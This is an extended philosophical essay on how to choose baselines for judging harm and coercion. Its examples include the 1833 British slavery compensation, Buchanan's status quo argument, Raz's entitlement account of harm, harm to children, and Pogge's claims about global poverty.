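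William Edmundson used moral baselines to argue that a just criminal law is not coercive. If the state is justified in punishing thieves, its threat to punish them isn't a threat to make them worse off than they ought to be. Most people who write about politics assume the opposite, that the state is the clearest example of a coercer and has to justify itself for that reason. *Cause for coercion*, a paper on public health, makes the same assumption when it adopts Wertheimer's definition and then discusses when governments may use coercion. But under that definition, if "worse off than they ought to be" is a final verdict, a fully justified threat isn't coercion.

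The usual reply is that the moral judgement need not be final. Locking people up is the *kind* of act that normally wrongs them, which is enough to make the threat coercive even when the state has good reason to carry it out. Wertheimer and several others accept justified coercion on roughly these grounds, though Edmundson thinks a moral baseline, properly understood, gives them no reason to. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* considers a police officer who threatens to shoot a gunman unless he lets his victim go. It argues that a threat made to defend someone isn't wrong even at first sight, so its wrongness can't be what makes it coercive. It also argues that we need a word for what the officer and the gunman have in common. The state stops private groups from forcing their will on others, even for noble ends, and the natural explanation is that these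 groups are using coercion. The paper proposes looking at the coercer's power instead of comparing the victim's situation with a baseline.

Edmundson's argument has a close parallel for harm. If a burglar deserves two years in prison and serves two years, justice has been done, and an entitlement baseline implies that the sentence did no harm. A defender of this baseline could reply, as Wertheimer might, that prison deprives people of something they normally have a right to. But that changes the baseline from what the state owes this burglar to how the burglar would have fared as an innocent person. It seems more natural to say that the state harms the burglar and is justified in doing so, which requires a baseline that doesn't already take the justification into account.

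## Can an unjust status quo serve as the default?

In August 1833 the British Parliament passed an Act abolishing slavery in most of the empire. Anson and Bennett (2022) report in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43* that the Act freed more than 800,000 people and that their owners were granted £20 million for lost "property", or about £25 for each person freed. That was 40% of the Treasury's annual income and about 5% of British GDP, according to Tax Justice Network (2020), and taxpayers did not finish paying off the debt until 2015. A University College London project described in REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, has documented awards to 46,000 owners. The people they had enslaved got no money. Most had to keep working unpaid for several years as "apprentices", as Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* explains.

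The Act's full title, which Anson and Bennett's paper quotes, calls the owners "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves". Parliament was measuring their loss against the law as it had stood until then. The result changes with the baseline. Suppose the Act leaves a typical owner at 90 after compensation and a typical freed person, now an apprentice, at 30. These figures, like the others, are made up.

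| Baseline | Comparison situation | Owner there | Freed person there | Who suffers harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, just before the Act | Slavery | 100 | 20 | The owner, by 10 |
| Inaction: Parliament does nothing | Slavery continues | 100 | 20 | The owner, by 10 |
| Counterfactual, if Parliament would otherwise have passed a bolder Act | Freedom at once, no compensation | 80 | 50 | The freed person, by 20 |
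| Normal course, judged by employment in Britain | Paid work | 75 | 45 | The freed person, by 15 |
| Entitlement | Freedom at once, and wages for past work | 60 | 70 | The freed person, by 40 |

One can plausibly say that abolition harmed the owners but was justified, just as prison harms the burglar. It is harder to accept that the Act harmed only the owners and simply benefited the freed people, who still had years of unpaid work ahead of them. But that follows if the baseline is slavery as it stood in 1833. Several serious thinkers have nevertheless argued that reform should start from existing holdings, whether or not they are just.

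### Buchanan's argument from agreement

The best-known argument comes from James Buchanan, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1986. He set it out in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). With some steps that Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, takes from Buchanan's other work, it goes like this:

1. Reformers always begin with the rules in force. "We start from here", Buchanan wrote, because no other set of rules exists.
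2. Values are subjective, so nobody has an objective standard for ranking one set of rules above another.
3. Agreement is therefore the only evidence that a change is an improvement. Changing the basic rules requires the consent of everyone whose rights would change.
4. People who stand to lose will consent only if they receive compensation. It isn't enough that the winners *could* compensate them. The winners must actually pay.
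5. So reformers have to buy out the people whom the present rules favour, even if those rules are unjust.

Buchanan denied that this was a defence of existing rules, since almost everyone would privately prefer some alternative. He also thought that better-off people would sometimes willingly accept less. In his example, A and B would have 10 and 2 units of goods in anarchy, where they fight over everything. They agree to disarm, which leaves them with 15 and 7. Years later, A believes that B has grown stronger and that a return to anarchy would now give them 6 each. A may then accept a change to 13 and 9 to keep the peace.

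B gains 2 units in this story because A is afraid. If B had stayed weak, A would have had no reason to give up anything, however unfairly A had got the 15. Such an agreement may well be the best way to avoid a fight, but its terms depend on what people can extract from each other, not on what anyone has lost through injustice.

Buchanan applied his theory even to slavery, which he described as an agreement in which the weaker party accepts bondage to escape death. He never discussed what this implied for abolition, but Meadowcroft argues that the theory gives slave owners a veto over it. Buchanan would have let reformers ignore "unreasonable" people who block a change even though they would lose nothing by it, but slave owners lost a great deal from abolition.

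The philosopher David Gauthier objected that slaves would walk away if their masters took off the chains and sent the guards home. Buchanan replied that we can call an arrangement coercive only by comparing it with a feasible alternative. By that test, if slaves could not have lived independently, they had no such alternative, even if the only obstacle was the master who had captured them. This lets the master's own act set the baseline for judging him, which is the same mistake as starting the island case with the worker already on the beach and ignoring the kidnapping.

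Meadowcroft proposes adding a right to leave any arrangement, which would end the owners' veto. He thinks Buchanan's individualism can support this right, though Buchanan rejected such rights because they impose outside values on the parties. Buchanan seems right that the addition is substantial. A right that people have before they agree to anything is something others owe them, so Meadowcroft is in effect adding a small entitlement baseline.

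In *The Status Quo in Contractarian-Constitutionalist Perspective*, Vanberg (2004) separates the status quo's role as the unavoidable starting point for change from the question of whether it is any good. Both sides often confuse the two. Buchanan's first premise supports only the claim that change must start from the status quo, even one that was imposed by force.

The third premise goes further and gives supporters of existing rules extra power, as does any voting rule that requires more than a simple majority. If five people vote and change needs two-thirds, an existing rule survives with two supporters, while a rival needs four. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, take this objection seriously but reply that the critics then need another way to judge whether the status quo is legitimate, and that this is just as hard to provide. In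 the case of slavery, though, this difficulty doesn't favour the owners, because keeping slavery until they consent imposes their values on the people they enslave.

### Disagreement, expectations and existing value

Munger and Vanberg's reply is a version of a more general argument from disagreement. People disagree deeply about who deserves what, and courts have to protect somebody's possession while the dispute lasts. Existing holdings are usually the only ones that everyone can identify without first settling it, so they are the natural default until then.

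This is a good argument about procedure, but it doesn't support the status quo as a measure of harm, because not knowing who has been wronged is different from knowing that nobody has. A default that lasts until everyone agrees also gives those who benefit from it a reason to keep disagreeing.

The argument from reliance comes closer to supporting a measure of harm. Buchanan describes the status quo as a set of shared expectations. Owning land, for example, consists of a shared expectation that others will keep off it. People spend money and effort on plans that rely on these expectations. A sudden change in the rules wastes that money and effort, and can leave people worse off than if the old rule had never existed, as with Flora's neighbour and the orchids. So whoever changes the rules should give notice or pay compensation.

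Munger and Vanberg cite *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld a constitutional right to abortion. One of Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's reasons was that a whole generation had grown up assuming women had this right. The Court overturned the decision in 2022, so even judges don't always protect people's reliance on existing law.

This argument would have justified less compensation than the British slave owners received. It covers what people spent because they trusted a rule, not everything they hoped to gain from it, and it weakens once they have been warned. Parliament had outlawed the slave trade in 1807, and the House of Commons passed resolutions anticipating emancipation in 1823, so anyone who bought a plantation in 1830 was taking a known risk.

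Much also depends on what makes an expectation "legitimate". The owners' expectations were legitimate in the sense that the law had encouraged them, but not in the sense of being fair to the people they enslaved. Owners whom the law had misled might have had a complaint against Parliament, which was responsible for the law, but not against the enslaved people, who had promised them nothing.

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for favouring what already exists. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argued that some existing things are valuable in themselves, and that valuing such a thing properly means wanting *that thing* to survive, not just wanting as much value as possible in the world. We therefore have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something slightly better. Someone who would destroy a fine old painting to make room for a slightly better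 one doesn't properly value the old one. Cohen allowed that a big enough improvement could outweigh this reason.

If Cohen is right, comparing how things were before and after a change can reveal a loss that doesn't show up in total well-being. But he did not want to conserve injustice, and a slaveholder's title to another person has none of the value he had in mind. The homes and gardens that enslaved people had made for themselves are better examples of that value. His argument counts against the many Caribbean planters who, after emancipation, charged freed people rent for the cottages and plots they had long used, or evicted them.

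### The law's part in making the status quo

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale points out in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) that a government that protects property forces everyone but the owner to leave it alone, even those who would use it peacefully. He was attacking the idea that the government stays out of things by leaving holdings alone, which some people use to defend the status quo as the neutral choice.

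Hale considers a worker who owns nothing. No law forbids eating in general, but all the food belongs to other people, and property law forbids the worker to eat it, farm their land or use their machines without permission. The worker has to accept some employer's terms or starve, partly because of the law. Hale thought workers coerced their employers too, by threatening to leave. He insisted that calling something coercive does not condemn it, and he did not conclude that employment was wrong.

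Hale's argument undermines the inaction row in the table. If Parliament had "done nothing" in 1833, colonial courts would still have upheld the owners' titles, and soldiers would still have put down revolts. Thomas Pogge has since made a related point about the rules of the world economy.

In an influential 1987 article, *Lochner's Legacy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this way of thinking to the US Constitution. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week. On Sunstein's reading, the Court treated the wealth and bargaining power that people had under the common law as a natural starting point, even though judges had made the common law. Enforcing a baker's contract therefore seemed neutral, while limiting his hours seemed to be taking sides.

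In 1937 the US Supreme Court upheld a minimum wage for women. It reasoned that when employers pay too little to live on, the public has to make up the difference, which is in effect "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". A minimum wage takes money from employers if the baseline is what they were already paying, but it ends a subsidy if the baseline is a living wage. Sunstein develops the argument in a later book, *The Partial Constitution*, arguing that the status quo is rarely neutral because for centuries the law of property and contract has shaped what Americans own.

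David Bernstein's *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* challenges Sunstein's history, including his claim that judges of the *Lochner* era took the common law to be part of nature. Even if Bernstein is right about the judges, the law helped determine who owned what.

That doesn't show that existing holdings are unjust, since a fair distribution would also need laws to protect it. Hale and Sunstein remove one defence of the status quo baseline, that using it involves no choice, but anyone they convince still has to find a better baseline.

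### History, equality and prediction

Judges face this choice of baseline when a government attaches conditions to a benefit. Simons (1989), in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, thinks courts should examine a condition that is purely a threat as strictly as a direct penalty for exercising a constitutional right, and a pure offer less strictly. Whether a condition is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, as with the employer's demand for Sunday work. The legal scholar Seth Kreimer, in the 1984 article *Allocational Sanctions*, compared three possible baselines: history, equality and prediction.

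Suppose a city pays poor tenants a housing grant of $500 a month, then decides to pay it only to those who don't criticise the mayor. Nadia already gets the grant, and Omar is applying for the first time. Both criticise the mayor.

| Baseline | Question | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Has this person had the grant before? | Threat | Offer |
| Equality | Do other tenants in the same position get it? | Threat | Threat |
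| Prediction | Would the city pay this person if it could not impose the condition? | Threat if so, offer if not | Threat if so, offer if not |

A baseline set by history is a status quo baseline, and it shares the fault of protecting those who already have something. Under it, a day without a beating also counts as an offer to Nozick's slave, who is beaten daily. A baseline set by prediction is closer to a counterfactual one, and it rewards spite. If the mayor would rather scrap the grant than let a critic receive it, the condition on the grant counts as an offer. Prediction can also carry old injustices forward, as when a court estimates an injured girl's future earnings from what women have earned in the past.

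Equality works best as a baseline in this case, because Omar differs from a successful applicant only in criticising the mayor. But it can miss an injustice that everyone in the comparison group shares. An enslaved person in Jamaica was doing no worse than other enslaved people there, just as a beaten wife may be doing no worse than other wives where wife-beating is common. To find the injustice of slavery, we have to compare the enslaved person with free people, because the enslaved were entitled to freedom too.

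### Trying the change in reverse

People may also prefer the status quo because of a mistake in reasoning. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Part of their evidence is a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose their current combination, as did 58.3% of those with the unreliable supply. Fewer than 6% of either group chose the other group's combination.

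Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. People who think it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present level happens to be better than the levels on either side. It could be a local optimum, but most levels are not. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, which many people would not want to raise by genetic engineering and would certainly not want to lower.

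There are good answers to the test. The United States might be right to keep its units of measurement because switching to metric would be expensive. People may also reasonably refuse a change that would probably bring a small gain but could bring a disaster. A British politician in 1833 who wanted neither more slavery nor less would have had to give an answer of this kind, perhaps about planters' debts or the risk of disorder. But the benefits of abolition continue after the one-time burden of the transition.

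Bostrom and Ord add a second test to separate the merits of a change from the drawbacks of making it. In their example, a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and people take a permanent gene therapy that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Hardly anyone would put new poison in the water to prevent the increase. This suggests that the higher level would have been better from the start, and that people would have objected to it only because of the transition or a bias.

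These tests concern whether a change would have good consequences overall. They can't determine whom it harms, because a change that is good overall can still leave some people worse off. They also don't refute Cohen. Someone who wants to keep a particular painting can explain why they oppose swapping it for either a better or a worse one, since they would lose it both ways. But Bostrom and Ord give us a reason to distrust the feeling that existing arrangements need no defence, which is relevant to who should bear the burden of proof.

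### Defaults that can give way

One compromise is to treat existing holdings as rightful until someone proves that they came from a wrong. Courts do roughly this when they presume that the person in possession of something owns it. But the presumption need not favour the holder. In Somerset's case (1772), Lord Mansfield held that slavery was so odious that only positive law could support it. England had no such law, so James Somerset, whose master wanted to ship him to Jamaica, went free. Jamaica did have such laws, so Mansfield's reasoning left slavery there untouched. If people can overturn a default only on legal grounds, they have little recourse when the law itself is unjust.

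A more modest default settles who has to prove their case but leaves open who was wronged. Suppose a family farms a field worth 100, and their neighbours say that the family's grandfather stole it. The records have burned, and the remaining evidence makes the theft 60% likely. The court requires 75%, so the family keeps the field. If the court treats the family's holding as rightful, it must conclude that the neighbours have lost nothing. Under the modest default, it concludes only that the neighbours haven't proved their case, although they have probably suffered a harm of 100. The court could then reopen the case if new papers turned up, or the state could offer the neighbours help in the meantime.

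Using an unjust status quo as the default is most defensible when people are uncertain, because it helps them to act without pretending that the uncertainty has gone. This defence would not have helped the slave owners, because an owner who claimed compensation had to show how many people they held, and that evidence also proved the wrong.

Another compromise is to change things gradually and compensate people for part of their losses. This can work well when the old rule was merely inefficient. Suppose a city limits the number of taxi licences, a driver borrows $200,000 to buy one, and the city then decides to lift the limit. If the city phases in the change over five years and refunds some of the price, it protects the driver from ruin, and passengers only wait a little longer for lower fares.

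The 1833 Act followed the same pattern, except that the victims had to wait. The £20 million was less than half the enslaved people's market price, and the apprentices' unpaid work made up part of the difference. Pennsylvania's abolition law of 1780 cost the owners even less. It kept people who were already enslaved in slavery, and children born to enslaved mothers after that date had to serve until they were 28. If owners deserved any protection from sudden loss, the government that had upheld their titles should have paid for that protection and freed everyone at once.

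Paying the owners may still have been the right decision. Anson and Bennett describe the money as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition, and Meadowcroft notes that it arguably prevented a conflict like the American Civil War. But in that case the £20 million was more like a ransom than damages. A ransom doesn't compensate the kidnapper for a harm or reduce what he owes the victim.

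## What the person was owed

The entitlement baseline was the only one of the five for the 1833 Act that took account of the freed people's past work. It counts people as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been had they received what they were owed. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* doesn't include it among the three main accounts of harm, but the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz defended it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Tahzib quotes him as writing, "One can harm another by denying him what is due to him."

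Raz thought people overlook this because they assume harming people means leaving them worse off than before. In his view, we also harm people if we leave them worse off than they should be at that time, even if we owed them an improvement.

### Whose duties, and to whom

Immerman states one version, the moral-minimum account:

*An act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done the moral minimum.*

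People do the moral minimum when they meet all their obligations and go no further. Knight would have done so by nodding calmly at Phil, ignoring him or wishing him a pleasant day. Shooting Phil would have fallen short of the minimum, and giving him a kidney would have gone beyond it. David Boonin discusses a similar account in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* (2014).

The moral minimum covers the agent's duties to everyone. Raz's version, which we can call a duty-based baseline, is narrower because it covers only what the agent owes *to the person affected*. A rights-based baseline is how the person would have fared if their rights had been respected. It may leave out some duties, such as a stranger's duty to rescue a swimmer who has no right to be rescued. But it can take into account what everyone does, not just what the agent does.

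In Rival Gangs, if the killer alone had done his duty, the other gangster would have killed the politician, so the politician was not harmed on the moral-minimum and duty-based baselines. He was harmed on a rights-based baseline, because he would still be alive if everyone had respected his rights. The rights-based baseline is less helpful in Near Accident. If everyone had respected the pedestrian's rights, the driver would have been watching the road and nobody would have skinned a knee. The pedestrian is worse off than on that baseline, but because of the driver, not the bystander. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* separates the question of what it is to suffer harm from that of who is responsible for it. A baseline that assumes everyone behaves well can help only with the first question.

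### Neglect, habits and worse alternatives

On all these versions, Knight harms Phil. Knight owed it to Phil not to choke him, and it doesn't matter that Knight would otherwise have done something worse.

They also count Bob's neglect of his dog as a harm, because he owed it food and care. This holds even for the starving dog from the mountain. Bob took on a duty to feed it when he brought it home, even though it would have died sooner without him. Habits make no difference either. The violent husband harms his wife because he owes it to her not to be violent, however often he has been, and the colleague who stops buying coffee harms nobody because the coffee was never owed.

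Immerman holds that neglect can be very wrong without being a harm, and thinks that cases of neglect support the moral-minimum account less than they seem to. Immerman also notes that the account applies only to agents, since a falling branch has no moral minimum to meet, but doubts that this limit matters much in ethics.

### Dog Attack and the in-laws

Immerman's main objection comes from a case called Dog Attack. A parent is walking with a toddler when an angry dog runs out of a house and is about to attack the child. The parent throws a rock at the dog, which is the only way to stop it. The dog yelps and runs away with an injured shoulder.

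The parent had a duty to protect the child and did only what that duty required. The dog is therefore exactly as well off as it would have been if the parent had done the moral minimum, so the account implies that the rock did not harm it. That implication is clearly wrong, because the parent did harm the dog, even though it was right to do so.

The moral-minimum account can also go wrong by counting help as harm. In another of Immerman's examples, someone promises their spouse to do something nice for the in-laws and falls a little short. They have broken the promise but may still have helped the in-laws. Suppose they promised a weekend by the sea and gave the in-laws only a good lunch. The in-laws are worse off than if the person had kept the promise, so the account counts the lunch as a harm.

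Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent, so we can harm people while doing our duty and fail in our duty without harming anyone. Ordinary speech supports this. If a man complains that a police officer harmed him, the reply "I didn't do anything to him" sounds like a denial, while "I was just doing what I was supposed to" sounds like an excuse for the harm.

A duty-based baseline gets both cases right because it leaves out duties to third parties. The parent threw the rock because of a duty to the child, but the baseline includes only what the parent owed the dog. That presumably includes not injuring it, so in the baseline the dog is unhurt. This works only if the baseline includes duties even when something more important outweighs them. The promise about the weekend was made to the spouse, so the in-laws were owed nothing and the lunch was a benefit to them.

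With made-up figures, the two baselines compare as follows. The last two rows change the cases slightly.

| Case | Actual well-being | Had the agent done the moral minimum | Had the agent met all duties to the one affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent injures an attacking dog | 35 | 35, so no harm | 50, so a harm of 15 |
| The in-laws get lunch, after a promise to the spouse | 56 | 60, so a harm of 4 | 50, so no harm |
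| A parent breaks the arm of a man attacking the child | 35 | 35, so no harm | 35, so no harm |
| The in-laws get lunch, after a promise to them | 56 | 60, so a harm of 4 | 60, so a harm of 4 |

The changed cases show that the duty-based baseline doesn't entirely escape Immerman's lesson. Many people think that a man who attacks a child loses his right not to be struck, at least until he stops. If so, the parent had no duty not to break his arm, and the baseline implies that breaking it did him no harm. But a broken arm is a harm even to someone who has no right to complain of it. The same problem arises for the burglar who serves a deserved sentence, and for a boxer who suffers brain damage in a fight he agreed to, since his consent released his opponent from the duty not to hit him.

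The last row is more open to dispute. The in-laws are 6 better off than before but 4 short of what they were promised, much like the worker whose bonus fell short. Raz would say the person who made the promise harmed them. It seems more natural to say that they got less help than they were owed, unless they turned down another holiday because they were counting on this one.

### The circularity objection

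People often use harm to explain duties. They say that Knight must not choke Phil *because* it would harm him. An entitlement baseline makes this explanation circular:

1. Suppose an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done their duty to them.
2. To decide whether choking Phil harms him, we then have to know what Knight's duties to Phil are.
3. One of those duties, on most views, is not to harm him. W. D. Ross included such a duty in his list of basic duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930).
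4. To know whether that duty rules out choking, we have to know whether choking harms Phil, which is what we were trying to decide.

There is no contradiction here, but the duty not to harm becomes redundant. If Knight's other duties already forbid the choking, then the choking leaves Phil below the level he was owed, so it harms him and the duty not to harm forbids it too. If the other duties allow the choking, it doesn't leave Phil below that level, so it doesn't harm him and the duty not to harm allows it too.

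Immerman doesn't think this necessarily defeats the account, because people want an account of harm for various reasons, and not all of those reasons require leaving morality out. The bonus case isn't circular, because the employer's duty to pay comes from a promise, not from any claim about harm. We can therefore work out what the employer owed and then say that the worker is 3 short.

### Raz's reply and its price

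Raz accepts that what counts as harm depends on prior duties. He thinks that calling an act harmful means calling it wrong unless something justifies it. Harm is therefore "a normative concept acquiring its specific meaning from the moral theory" to which it belongs, and without such a theory Mill's harm principle has no definite content.

This allowed Raz to reconcile Mill's principle with a state that encourages people to live well, for example by paying for the arts or taxing gambling. He argued that a government owes its citizens an adequate range of valuable options. Failing to provide them therefore harms citizens, so a government that provides them is acting within the harm principle.

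Tahzib points out that on this view the harm principle explains almost nothing about why the state may interfere. The justification comes from a theory of what people are due, and "harm" is shorthand for that theory's conclusions. Søbirk Petersen (2020), in *Harm and Criminalization*, argues the same about criminal law. Once supporters of a harm principle use moral theory to decide which harms count, they can use it to decide what to criminalize without the principle. *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) calls the principle an "empty vessel" that advocates can fill with whatever they like.

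Tahzib illustrates the danger with a medieval inquisition. Its defenders could claim that people have an interest in salvation, that the government therefore owes them protection from heresy, and that tolerating heretics harms everyone else. Tahzib would exclude this argument by requiring the underlying theory to be at least minimally plausible, or faithful to the motives behind the harm principle. Either requirement excludes the inquisition, but only because we have judged its theory of what people are owed, which we would have had to do anyway. Tahzib accepts this, and suggests that philosophers should mostly stop arguing about harm and compare moral theories directly.

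Raz's reply is consistent, but it departs from the ordinary use of "harm". A mother who tells a visitor not to smoke near her baby because smoke harms the baby is giving a reason. On Raz's view, she is only reporting a conclusion about what the visitor owes the baby, and the actual reason is presumably the smoke's effect on the baby's lungs. Most people would say that effect is the harm.

Feinberg tried to keep both ideas by defining a harm, for the purposes of the criminal law, as a setback to someone's interests that is also wrongful. The setback can then supply the reason, while the requirement of wrongfulness excludes losses that people agreed to or suffered in fair competition. Feinberg offered no general theory of what is wrongful. As Tahzib recounts, he relied instead on fifteen maxims, for example that trivial losses don't count, nor do losses that a normally harmless act causes to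 someone unusually vulnerable. Tahzib objects that nothing explains why it should be these fifteen. Feinberg's definition also needs another baseline to measure the setback. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, considers several ways of building morality into the idea of harm and concludes that none yields a plausible version of the principle.

### Needs that come before duties

The circle would disappear if we could identify what people lack without first knowing what anyone owes them. In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi try to do this by treating a need as a fact about a living thing, not a moral claim. They focus on *absolute* needs, which a person cannot give up. A hunger striker still needs the food he refuses, whereas a would-be murderer no longer needs a weapon if he drops his plan.

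On this view, harm is roughly bodily damage, or a condition in the surroundings, that impairs an organism's ability to meet its needs. For people living as citizens, it also includes damage to their capacity to judge what is just and to form their own idea of a good life. Needs explain harms, and harms can help to explain duties. The rock harms the dog because it injures the dog's shoulder, whatever the parent's duty was. But this approach covers less than an entitlement baseline. Nobody has an absolute need for the last part of a promised bonus, so on this view the worker who is 3 short has probably suffered no harm.

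### Harm to children

The ethicist Monique Jonas argues that the usual baselines are unreliable for children. One of her examples is Amy, who is three and has had severe asthma since infancy. Her mother smoked throughout the pregnancy, and both parents smoke around her. Amy has never been healthy, so a comparison with her earlier condition shows no harm.

Another example is a child brought up on sugary food. Jonas thinks it is often unclear whether to compare this diet with brown rice and fresh fruit, which makes it bad, or with near-starvation, which makes it good. A defender of the counterfactual account could answer that we should compare it with whatever the parents would otherwise have served, but then the sugary diet counts as a benefit if they would otherwise have nearly starved the child.

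A duty-based baseline handles both examples as long as parents owe their children clean air and decent food. It is less reliable when nobody is at fault. Suppose Amy's parents had smoked in the 1920s, when few people knew the danger. If duties depend on what people could have known, her parents may not have breached any, but her asthma would have been just as bad.

Jonas therefore proposes an interest-based baseline, under which children are harmed when their interests are met less well than they ought to be. "Ought" here refers to an acceptable level, not to anyone's duty. Amy's interests fall short of that level whether or not her parents could have known better. The baseline is still moral, because someone has to decide what is acceptable, but applying it doesn't require knowing who owes what to whom.

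The paediatric ethicist Douglas Diekema has proposed something similar for deciding when the state may overrule parents. As *Harm is all you need?* explains, he measures harm to children by how far their basic needs are met. Parents who persistently fail to meet those needs cause harm, and the state should intervene if the failures are significant and serious.

A fixed level of well-being also has weaknesses as a baseline. Suppose the acceptable level is 70. Foster parents take in a neglected child at 30 and raise the child's well-being to 60. The child is still below 70, so the baseline implies that the foster parents have done harm, which they obviously haven't. Now suppose a boy breaks his sister's fingers, and her well-being falls from 95 to 80. She is still above 70, so the baseline misses a plain case of harm.

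Jonas concludes that we should keep several baselines, including her own, and use them in different contexts. This works well when people are asking different questions. A social worker deciding whether a family needs help can ask whether the child's interests are acceptably met. A judge deciding whether to remove the child also has to consider how the child would fare in care, which calls for a counterfactual baseline. To decide whether the parents are to blame, we need to know what they owed the child.

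Relying on context to choose the baseline works less well when people bring different baselines to the same question. Suppose a father has cut down his drinking and tells the judge that his daughter is much better off than she was a year ago. The social worker replies that she still often goes without meals. Both are right, and both are speaking in the same context. The social worker's comparison should probably carry more weight, because the judge has to decide whether the girl will be safe at home, and the home could have improved a great deal and still be unsafe.

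## When failing to help counts as harming: the case of global poverty

On an entitlement baseline, a father who lets his daughter go without meals harms her, because he owes her the meals. A stranger owes her far less. But suppose she is starving and the stranger owes her at least a spare sandwich. By the same reasoning, the stranger harms her by keeping it, despite having done nothing to her. If that is right, the line between harming people and failing to help them is in trouble. The argument goes like this:

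1. You harm people if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had given them what you owed them.
2. You owe some help to people in desperate need whom you can easily help.
3. So you harm those people if you withhold that help.
4. You have a strict duty not to harm people, which only very weighty reasons can override.
5. So you have an equally strict duty to help people in desperate need, as part of your duty not to harm.

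We can call this the collapse argument, because the duty to help collapses into the duty not to harm. Under this argument, withholding a benefit is a harm only if the benefit was owed. For example, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping a set of golf clubs, because he doesn't owe them to Robin.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the rest, so anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4:

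- Libertarians reject premise 2. They have to say that someone who watches a child drown in a shallow pond has breached no duty to the child.
- Defenders of the inaction baseline reject premise 1. For them, letting the child drown is a failure to benefit, however wicked. Defenders of the counterfactual baseline reject it too, though some of them reach step 3 by another route, as Feit does with Batman's change of mind.
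- Others reject premise 4. They can agree that keeping the sandwich is a harm, but add that some harms are much easier to justify than others.
- A compromise is to revise premise 1 so that "what you owed them" leaves out help.

### Pogge's claim about the rich countries

In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge defends a conclusion about the world's poor much like step 5, but tries to reach it without premise 2. Many people in rich countries believe that they must not harm poor foreigners, that they have at most a weak duty to help them, and that they don't cause these foreigners' poverty. Pogge grants the first two beliefs for the sake of argument and denies the third. In his view, the citizens of rich countries, together with the ruling elites of most poor ones, impose global rules that foreseeably keep billions of people poor even though better rules are available.

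Pogge's examples include World Trade Organization (WTO) rules that let rich countries keep high tariffs on poor countries' goods and pay large subsidies to their own farmers. He also objects that whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow money in its name, which encourages coups and helps dictators stay in office.

Better rules need not cost much. Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, reports that, by the World Bank's measure, 44% of humanity lived on less than $2 a day in 2001. If they had received another 0.9% of the world's output, they would all have reached that line.

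Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, gives two reasons why it matters to Pogge that this is harm. The practical reason is that people who ignore appeals for help may still feel responsible for what they cause. The moral reason is that Pogge thinks someone who saves $80 by not sponsoring a child in Mali, who then dies, acts less wrongly than someone who kills such a child for $80.

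### The past, a world without conquest, and a state of nature

Whether global rules harm the poor depends on what we compare them with. In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, Risse considers three baselines and thinks we can use only one of them, a comparison with the past. Pogge prefers a fourth baseline, how the poor would fare under a just order.

| Baseline | Comparison situation | Risse's verdict | Pogge's verdict |
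|---|---|---|---|
| The past | The world in 1820 or 1950 | The order has greatly benefited the poor | Progress is no defence of an unjust order |
| No global order | A world that Europeans never conquered | Nobody can know | If so, it can't excuse the rich |
| State of nature | No institutions, and fair shares of natural resources | Could show that something is wrong, but not who is to blame | The case against the rich doesn't need it |
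| A just order | Rules that fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible | The order is imperfectly developed, not unjust | The rich are harming the poor |

Risse compares the present with the past and finds large improvements. In 1820, 75% of people lived on less than $1 a day, adjusted for prices, compared with slightly more than 20% around 2000. Between 1950 and 1999, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years, and average income from $1,093 to $3,100. Worldwide, literacy rose from 54% to 79%, and infant deaths fell from 156 to 54 per thousand births. Risse concludes that, as far as we can tell, the global order has benefited the poor.

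As in Slow Decline, a before-and-after comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the global order rather than from other things, such as new vaccines. Risse answers that the countries that shaped the order also produced most of the advances in medicine and farming. But those countries might have made the same advances under different rules. To credit the order with the gains, we would have to know how the poor would have fared without it, and Risse thinks nobody can know that.

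He has good reasons for thinking so. We can estimate how Poland would have done outside the European Union by looking at similar countries, but we have no other world to compare with ours. A world without European conquest would also contain different people making different choices. Whatever made a region easy to conquer might also have kept it poor, so we can't assume that Africa would have prospered if Europeans had left it alone. These reasons count equally against crediting the global order and blaming it.

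Pogge once invited readers to imagine a state of nature that could match the real world, where 34,000 young children died every day from hunger and preventable diseases. But he says he discusses such baselines only defensively. If nobody can know how the poor would have fared without the global order, the claim that they would have fared just as badly can't excuse the rich.

He also disputes the optimistic account of the past. The number of people living on less than $2 a day rose slightly, from 2,497 million in 1987 to 2,505 million in 2004, although their share of the world's population fell from 50% to 39%. But his main point is that even real progress wouldn't justify the order. Suppose someone had defended American slavery in 1845 by arguing that slaves were a shrinking share of the population, ate better than before and suffered fewer whippings. Even if all this had been true, the slaves'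 claim to freedom would have been just as strong.
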